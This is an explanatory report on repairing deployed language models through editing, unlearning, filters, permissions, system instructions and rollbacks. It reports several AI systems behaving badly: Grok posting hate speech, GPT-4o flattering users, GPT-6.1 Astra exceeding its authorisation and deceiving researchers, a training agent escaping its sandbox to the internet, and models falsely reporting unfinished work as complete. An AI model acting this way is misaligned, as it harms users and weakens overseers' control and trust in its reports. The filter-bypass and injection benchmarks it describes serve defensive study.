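With the toxicity prefix alone, the toxic rate in this experiment was 43%. Adding a fix for gender bias raised it by an amount that depended on the method. Averaging two separately trained prefixes brought the rate back to 100%, the same as with no patch. Freezing the toxicity prefix and training a second one alongside it gave 83%. Training the original prefix further on bias, with half the data drawn from the toxicity task, gave 58%. After a third fix was added for harmful requests, the combined prefixes refused 94% to 100% of those requests, but the toxic rate rose to 85% for the single prefix and 93% for the stacked ones. Each new patch therefore has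 to go through the tests for all the earlier ones.

#### Thousands of edits

Direct edits accumulate in far larger numbers because facts keep changing. Liu and colleagues tested two widely used editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After about 2,000 edits made one at a time, the edits stopped working and the model lost its general language ability. Making 10,000 edits together in one calculation didn't cause either problem.

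Liu and colleagues base their explanation on how far the weights can drift. MEMIT calculates each edit without regard to earlier ones, so each can add a similar amount to the size of the weight matrix, and the upper limit on growth rises in proportion to the number of edits, $t$. AlphaEdit takes earlier keys into account, which reduces the possible effect of edit number $t$ to roughly $1/t$. The limit then grows like $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1t$, or about $\log t$. Liu and colleagues' own method updates the weights at each step to what they would have been if all the edits so far had been made together, and its limit doesn't depend on $t$.

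After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited prompts, and its MMLU score was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. But on one of the two test sets, it gave its original answer to only 11.3% of unrelated prompts after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. Here too, the MMLU score stayed high despite extensive damage to nearby behaviour.

Other groups have found the same collapse and proposed different remedies. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that earlier editing methods destroyed almost all general language ability, typically within 4,000 edits, while its own method mostly preserved it over 20,877. *HiEdit* (2026) found that the oldest edits were the most likely to fail. Storing edits outside the original weights can avoid these problems. In tests described in *MEMOIR* (2025), GRACE, a method that does this, still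 answered every edited prompt correctly after 7,000 edits and left unrelated answers unchanged. However, it gave the new answer to only 31% of rephrased questions, compared with 85% for the method introduced in that paper.

Accumulated edits don't always do harm. According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), several recent editors share a normalisation step that makes early edits stabilise later ones. The collapse therefore seems to depend on how an editor calculates its changes, and a developer could avoid it by choosing a better editor. An editor that prevents collapse can still damage unrelated answers.

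#### Repeated deletions

Unlearning requests also arrive one after another, for example when people ask a company to remove their personal data. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to delete data from Llama-3-8B. A single deletion did little harm, but after 25 in a row the model had lost accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep as well as the material it was supposed to forget. They attribute part of this to overlap between requests. If every request contains the words "my name is", each deletion makes those words less likely, and the model eventually loses them altogether.

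*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared making deletions in sequence on one model with making the same deletions separately on fresh copies. At a similar level of forgetting, the model lost more general ability when the deletions were made in sequence, and the gap grew with each request.

A new deletion can also undo an old one, since both change the same weights. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to prevent this by restricting each update. They save a summary of the activations that earlier deleted material produces at each layer, and replace the gradient $G$ with

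$$G' = G(I - Q),$$

where $Q$ projects onto those saved activations. For any activation $x$ that the summary covers, $Qx = x$ and so $G'x = 0$, which means that the update leaves the layer's response to $x$ unchanged. Belieni and colleagues report that this preserved more general ability without weakening the forgetting. The protection doesn't extend to paraphrases of the deleted text, because their activations may fall outside the summary.

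*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes both problems occurring together. Later deletions became less and less effective, and material deleted earlier reappeared. The paper leaves language models to future work, so its findings may not apply to them.

### Deleted material that returns

Unlearned material can return even without further deletions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data about different people restored forgotten answers when the sentence structure was the same, while data about the same people in another format did not. An earlier benchmark study concluded that a shared topic mattered most, so the cause is still disputed. Under either explanation, a customer who fine-tunes the model could accidentally restore deleted material.

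*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) helps explain why this is possible, using a small experiment with artificial grammars. Researchers trained a network on a grammar, fine-tuned it on a version with some rules missing, and then trained it on the full grammar again. The longer the fine-tuning had suppressed the missing rules, the more slowly the network relearned them. At the simplest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from scratch. Longer suppression may therefore make unlearning more durable, though real language models may not follow the same pattern.

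Quantization can restore deleted material without further training. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.43, a compressed format with steps of 0.1 rounds both values to 0.4 and the change disappears. A 4-bit format has 16 possible values and an 8-bit format has 256, so 8-bit steps are about 17 times finer over the same range and preserve many more small changes. This matches the results in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), where 8-bit copies of Llama-2-7B mostly behaved like the uncompressed unlearned model and 4-bit copies did much worse. Gradient ascent alone destroyed almost all of the model's usefulness, which is the only reason its unlearning appeared to survive 4-bit compression.

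Small changes protect the rest of the model, but they are also easier to lose. Several new methods try to avoid this trade-off. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports little recovery of the deleted text after 4-bit compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports similar protection from a method that changes only about 0.1% of the weights. Belieni and colleagues point out that putting the deletion in a separate adapter creates a different weakness, because the original weights still contain the material and anyone who runs them without the adapter can recover it.

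## Instructions, filters and permissions around the model

Retraining Alder-2 could take weeks, and customers will keep running migrations in the meantime. Alder can act sooner by changing the controls around the model, which determine who can use it, what it reads and what its output can do. The table lists five controls in the order a request to a hosted model usually reaches them. The times are approximate.

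| Control | What it takes in | What it can stop | Time to change | Dependence on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access tier | The customer's identity and approved uses | Use by people without approval | Minutes for one account, longer to vet a customer | Low for the check itself, high for the choice of what to restrict |
| System instructions | The whole conversation, through the model | Behaviour the model will avoid when told to | Minutes | High |
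| Input filter | The request, and often files and search results | Requests that look dangerous | Minutes for a threshold, weeks for retraining | Moderate |
| Tool permissions | An action, its details and the account behind it | Any action outside the permitted set | Minutes to days | Low |
| Output filter | The reply, often together with the request | Replies that look harmful | Minutes for a threshold, weeks for retraining | High |

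### Access tiers

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company released one model under two names in June 2026. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict filters and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted use of its models' hacking abilities only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

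An access tier can keep a dangerous ability away from strangers, but it doesn't detect failures in an approved customer's session. For example, Alder could restrict unsupervised migrations to customers who promise to check the results themselves. Alder-2 would still make as many false reports to those customers, but fewer reports would go unnoticed.

The same identity check can work for any model if the developer knows who its customers are. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

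### System instructions and the Grok failure

Alder could add an instruction telling Alder-2 to run the comparison before reporting and to state how many records it copied. The instruction would reach every customer on Alder's servers within minutes. A bad instruction would spread just as quickly, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found in July 2025.

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that handles requests before they reach the model. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies that morning and began investigating. The update had been live for 16 hours by the time the company disabled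 the chatbot, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI found the cause through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones produce a behaviour. It identified three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to repeat hate speech already present in a thread.

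To run such a test, investigators replay the posts that drew bad replies, first with all the instructions and then with one line removed, and count the bad replies each time. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing, so investigators also have to remove lines together or add them one at a time to a clean set of instructions. xAI's statement includes no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

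xAI fixed the problem without retraining the model. It deleted the old code, restructured the surrounding system and published the new instructions. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, it described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". The weights hadn't changed, but Grok's response to those three lines still came from its training, and another model might have responded differently.

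Grok's instructions caused other problems that year. Fortune (2025) reported that in February an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. A week after the July failure, xAI changed the instructions again because Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own views, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Instructions are so easy to change that a company may skip the tests it would run on new weights. Alder could avoid this by testing each change on a fixed set of old failures and ordinary requests before it goes live.

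### The same instruction in different models

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, measured in *IH-Benchmark* how reliably models keep to an instruction when lower-priority input contradicts it. They tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system instructions. In others, a document or web page returned by a tool contained instructions the user never gave. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

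Each safeguard also had three versions. A system rule could be plain, strengthened with a warning to ignore attempts to override it, or strengthened further with a set refusal that the model had to give. For tools, the system instructions contained no warning about untrusted content, a short one or a detailed one. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which the model complied.

| Model | Plain rule | Strengthened rule | Rule with set refusal | No tool warning | Short tool warning | Detailed tool warning |
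|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 31.0 | 63.7 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8 | 96.0 | 68.6 | 56.0 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

The detailed warning almost tripled Grok's compliance and had no effect on Qwen's. Adding the set refusal raised Qwen's score by 11 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 47. Some of DeepSeek's drop may come from replies that followed the rule but didn't give the set refusal, because a reply had to do both to pass. Even so, wording tuned on Qwen would have been a poor choice for DeepSeek.

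Putting a rule in the system instructions can also make one model more likely to follow it and another less likely. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models pairs of conflicting demands, such as two different output formats. In one condition, one demand came from the system and the other from the user. In the control condition, both were in the user's message. Three models followed the system's demand more often than expected from the control, with the largest effect in Gemma-4-31B. Three others, two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, followed it less often than expected, and the remaining two showed no effect.

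Translating instructions can also change how well models follow them. In *Imperative Interference* (2026), switching from English to Spanish lowered average adherence by 13.8% in Anthropic's Haiku and raised it by 8.5% in a Mistral model. Haiku always followed one rule about committing code when the rule was in English, but never when it was in Mandarin.

Alder would therefore need to test its new line separately on Alder-2, Alder-1 and the insurer's fine-tune. It would also need to test the line in long sessions, because the reminders in Anthropic's incident replays lost much of their effect within three turns.

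### Input filters

An input filter classifies a request before the model answers. Anthropic's filters also check files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger them, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When a filter on Fable 5 fires, the system usually passes the request to a less capable model. Biology requests go to Opus 5 and hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

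Anthropic decides separately for each model what to filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model because it is less capable in biology than Fable 5. The more capable Opus 5.5 has biology filters like Fable's. A fallback sends requests to a model with a different training history, so the developer has to test how that model handles those requests.

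#### Adding a new failure to a filter

Soon after Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting it to find software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic trained a new classifier on this behaviour and announced it on 30 June, less than three weeks after the government's order. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier's benefit was probably small, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

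Anthropic deliberately makes its filters block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A new way around a filter may then let through only the harmless requests in that margin. For Fable 5, the company used a wider margin than in any earlier launch and initially blocked almost all biology questions. On average, the launch filters were triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

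Anthropic later narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules that define what to block, asked experts to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The rewriting took several weeks. Changing the old classifier's threshold would have been much faster, but it would have let through a larger number of dangerous requests along with the harmless ones, because that classifier was worse at telling them apart.

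### Tool permissions

A language model can't delete a database record by itself. It writes a request to delete the record, and ordinary software either carries it out or returns an error. A permission is a rule in that software that allows or blocks requests based on the action, its details and the requesting account. If the account can only read the database, a deletion will fail whether the request came from Alder-2, Birch-5 or a person.

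Permissions carry over between models better than the other controls because they don't depend on the model following an instruction or on a filter detecting what the model wrote. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, the average model followed a written ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time, and a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time. If the customer disconnects the tools, the model can't call them even when it doesn't follow the ban. A working network block would have stopped the attacks in Anthropic's four incidents, regardless of what the models had inferred about their surroundings.

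A text filter is a weaker substitute because developers usually train it to recognise harmful content rather than unauthorised actions. For example, a request to pay an invoice contains no alarming words, even if the user never asked for the payment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the widely used filter Llama-Guard-3 on a curated set of cases, where it flagged 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which content from tools contains unauthorised instructions, it flagged only 54% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases.

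For the migrations, a customer could give the model an account that can read the old database but write only to the new one. The customer's own software could then run the comparison and mark the job complete only if all 4,000 records match. This would catch the failure in all five deployments, including the two that Alder doesn't control. The model could still write a false report, but the job's status would contradict it. Alder can only recommend this, because customers run most of the tools.

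Permissions don't prevent mistakes in permitted actions, so a model could still copy the wrong address into a field it is allowed to edit. They also have to cover every route to an action. Removing the delete tool achieves little if the model can run general commands that delete files, and a more capable model may find routes that its predecessor missed. Narrow permissions block some legitimate work, and asking a person to approve each exception causes delays. There seem to be few measurements of the blocked work and delays, so the case for permissions rests mainly on reasoning about how they work.

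### Output filters

An output filter checks the reply, often while the model is still generating it, and can cut it off partway. Anthropic has published designs for two generations of such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers. It trains the filters on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow or block.

The first generation of constitutional classifiers used one classifier for requests and another for replies. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

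*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to that system. A reply can look harmless without the request that produced it, so the new filter reads both together. Using a small language model to do this on every exchange took 50% more compute than the older system, so the researchers put a classifier that needs much less compute in front of it.

This first stage is a linear probe, which reads activations that the guarded model has already computed. At token $t$ it calculates

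$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ is a list of activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The system averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off. By their estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion weights.

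If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then adds the two raw scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the reply if the total is too high.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious bypasses per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
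| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single classifier reading request and reply | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

For the last row, Anthropic ran the filter alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused one query in 2,000. That refusal rate includes any harmful requests the system caught, so the false-alarm rate should be slightly lower.

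The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the previous-generation system in their table had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that drop. The evidence for fewer bypasses is also weak. Testers found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

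The probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Birch-5 has different activations, so Birch would have to train its own probe. Even an update to the same model could make a probe less accurate, though it is unclear by how much. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a tiny shift made a similar classifier no better than guessing, while it still assigned high confidence to its outputs. But they added artificial noise instead of testing real updates, and the noise may not have been tiny. Their formula adds random noise with a typical size of 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers in a vector of length 1, so the total noise has a length of about 0.6.

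### Resetting the threshold for another model

A filter that reads only text can run on any model's replies, but its scores may not mean the same thing for each model. One model may answer a harmless question at length, with many warnings about danger, while another answers it in a sentence. A filter trained mostly on short answers could give the long ones higher scores.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine filters on replies from ten models to prompts designed to get around safeguards. They measured calibration error, which compares a filter's stated confidence with how often it is right:

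$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \rvert.$$

The sum runs over groups of verdicts with similar confidence. Group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ verdicts, with average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$. If a filter averages 95% confidence in a group but is right 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 35 percentage points.

The original Llama-Guard had an error of 10.5% on replies from Llama2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest this is partly because Meta trained it on replies from Llama models. WildGuard was trained on replies from a wider range of models, but its error still ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's replies to 37.3% on Koala's. These filters and models are now old, and dividing one test set between ten models makes each figure noisier, but every filter's error varied widely across models.

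A developer has to find the right threshold by testing, because calibration error doesn't determine it. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 flags 0.1% of Alder-2's harmless replies but 1% of Alder-1's. Alder could collect 10,000 harmless replies from Alder-1 and raise the threshold until only ten score above it. It would then check how many confirmed failures still do. In their system without a probe, Cunningham and colleagues similarly set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

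The usual default threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice even before the model changes. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests filters in South-East Asian languages, found that ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-3 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms at about 0.1. A new threshold can't repair a filter that ranks harmless replies above harmful ones. In that case Alder would have to retrain the filter on Alder-1's replies.

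### What the controls cost and what they miss

False alarms affect some users more than others. A filter that fires in under 5% of sessions may never bother most users, but Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research because its filters block so much of that work. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any reply begins.

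Hidden controls make failures harder to diagnose. Fable 5 originally had a restriction, hidden from users, on work to develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers. A customer who doesn't know that a filter has acted may blame the weights, change a working instruction or report a failure that the developer can't reproduce.

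Filters also miss harms that don't show in the text. A filter trained to spot weapons or malware wouldn't block "All 4,000 records moved and verified", even if it were false. Alder could build a filter that compares the report with the tool log, but false reports are rare enough that most of its alarms would probably be mistaken. A filter that reads one conversation at a time also can't detect a harm that appears only across many. If the insurer's fine-tuned model offered slightly lower settlements to people with foreign names, each letter could look normal, and the model could write it without using a forbidden tool.

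## Rolling back, pausing and withdrawing a model

Some failures are too harmful for the developer to keep the model running behind a filter or a new instruction while working on a lasting fix. The developer can instead return users to an earlier version (a rollback), pause the model's training or internal use, or withdraw it from customers. All three can take effect within hours or days, but none of them repairs the model's weights.

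### Releasing in stages

A quick rollback depends on preparations made before the release. Suppose Alder has a corrected version of Alder-2, called Alder-2.1. Alder first tests the new version offline, using fixed sets of prompts and no real users, and compares the results with Alder-2's. It then moves 1% of users to the new version. Software picks these users at random and keeps them on that version, so Alder can compare two similar groups over several days. If the new version does no worse, Alder raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. Throughout, it keeps Alder-2 ready on enough machines to take the traffic back.

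The small group will reveal common problems but probably not rare ones. If Alder handles a million sessions a day, 1% of users produce about 10,000. By the earlier $3/n$ rule, a day without a failure puts a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. A failure that happens once in a million sessions has a 1% chance of appearing in the small group in any one day, but it will appear about once a day after full release. A one-week test can also miss slow harms, such as a user coming to rely on bad advice over several months.

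### What a rollback restores

A rollback sends requests to the earlier version again. To get the old behaviour back, Alder also has to restore the instructions, settings and filter thresholds used with Alder-2, since thresholds chosen for Alder-2.1 may not suit the earlier model.

Rolling back does not undo the newer version's actions. If it deleted records or sent emails, Alder has to find the affected customers in its logs and help each one. Many chat services also store memories, which are notes about a user that the software adds to later conversations. The old version will read any notes the faulty one wrote. Customers who rewrote their instructions for Alder-2.1, or fine-tuned it, will have products built around a model that Alder no longer serves.

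A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the failure. Returning everyone from Alder-2 to Alder-1 would not help with the migrations, because both models report unfinished work as complete. A rollback also brings back every fault that the update corrected.

### Answers that were right before an update

To weigh those gains and losses, a developer can run both versions on the same questions and calculate the negative flip rate, the share of all questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. The positive flip rate is the share that went from wrong to right. The two are related to overall accuracy by

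$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = \text{positive flips} - \text{negative flips}.$$

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, although 5% of answers go from right to wrong. Out of 100 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

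The update fixed nine answers and broke five. The two accuracy scores alone couldn't have shown this, because they are consistent with any negative flip rate from zero to 16%. A customer with 10,000 such requests a day would see 500 fail that used to work. The customer may have learned to check for the old model's usual mistakes, but nobody is checking where the new ones occur. Rolling back would repair those 500 requests but break the 900 that the update fixed.

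Some flips come only from the random choice of tokens. A model that always answers 75% of the questions correctly, always gets 15% wrong, and gets each of the remaining 10% right half the time has an accuracy of 80%. If the developer runs it twice without changing anything, about 2.5% of answers will go from right to wrong. A developer should measure this baseline before blaming an update for a 5% rate. The rate also gives every flip equal weight, so a misspelt name counts as much as a false report that a backup succeeded.

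### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update is unusually well documented because the company published two accounts of it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer successor, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes both the training and the decision to release the model. Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

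#### What changed in training

For each update, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April changes covered user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

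Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one. Two new signals, each with a weight of 0.3, score the flattering reply 0.4 higher. With one new signal, the honest reply still leads by $0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. With both, it trails by 0.04, and training favours flattery. OpenAI published no such figures and said only that each change may have played a part.

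#### Good test results and a vague warning

OpenAI's offline tests, which included mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

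No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while the company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. When a few testers' impressions conflicted with good numbers, OpenAI relied on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because one of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating, which training had just begun to reward. A model that has learned to win approval will score well on that rating whether or not its answers are any better. So although the test used new users, it wasn't a held-out test of the behaviour that mattered.

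#### The two-step fix

OpenAI began the wider release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. A slower release might have exposed far fewer people to the model in that time.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system instructions, and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring the old weights wouldn't by itself have removed any memories from those days.

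Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers test models early in some cases, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had already promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

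### Three decisions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic faced harder choices in 2026, at three different points in a model's life.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's September pause | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Shortly before release | Training and internal use | Three days after release |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic |
| Reason | Exceeding its authorisation and misdescribing its work | An agent in training reached the internet | A reported way around its filters |
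| Outcome | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days | Access returned on 1 July after 19 days |

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described the problem more mildly in a statement that appeared in Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. She said the model had improved in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. The second fault resembles the false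 migration reports. Jain's statement gave no failure rates, so we can't tell from it how large the regression was.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the choice of test matters. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A developer with only this test would have recorded a complete success. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found a change in the opposite direction in a simulated environment. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026), GPT-6 Astra developed and tested an unsanctioned attack at a rate of 38.8%, more than four times Sol's. The older GPT-5.5 almost never did such things, though the institute tested it less.

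OpenAI released a successor less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra a critical risk in cybersecurity and a high risk in biology and chemistry, so it expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the stricter safeguards might hinder some legitimate vulnerability research. Neither InfoCity nor Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports how often the new model exceeds its authorisation or misdescribes its work. Their coverage does not make clear whether OpenAI removed the faults that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 or is containing them with safeguards outside the model.

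#### The September pause

The September pause began when a research model, training in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and other internal use of its most capable models with tools. The pause applied inside the company and didn't withdraw any released model. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun on 20 September.)

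This was the second such interruption in three months. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI had also cut the number of connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication.

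OpenAI then had AI agents attack those remaining services. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that none of the routes was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI patched the software, tightened network security and resumed training. It now intends to train frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

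OpenAI published this account on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. A day earlier, NDTV reported, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The repairs in these reports all concern the models' surroundings, so, like tool permissions, they depend little on training history. They also don't make a model less inclined to look for a way out.

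#### Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 PM Eastern time on 12 June and withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide that evening. By 9:59 PM, requests for either model returned an error that directed customers to Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

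Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company was complying with the order but objected to it. The government's letter didn't specify the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the filters. Anthropic argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, because applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

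The strength of this objection depends on whether withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers anything. In Amazon's report, the model had produced working exploit code for one vulnerability. Every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, so withdrawal probably had little benefit. But Anthropic ran those tests after the order, and officials facing an unexplained bypass may not have wanted to wait. They also seem to have intended a short suspension. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the issue and return Fable to general release.

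The dispute exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools,
- how many different harmful tasks it works for,
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and
- how easily someone could find it.

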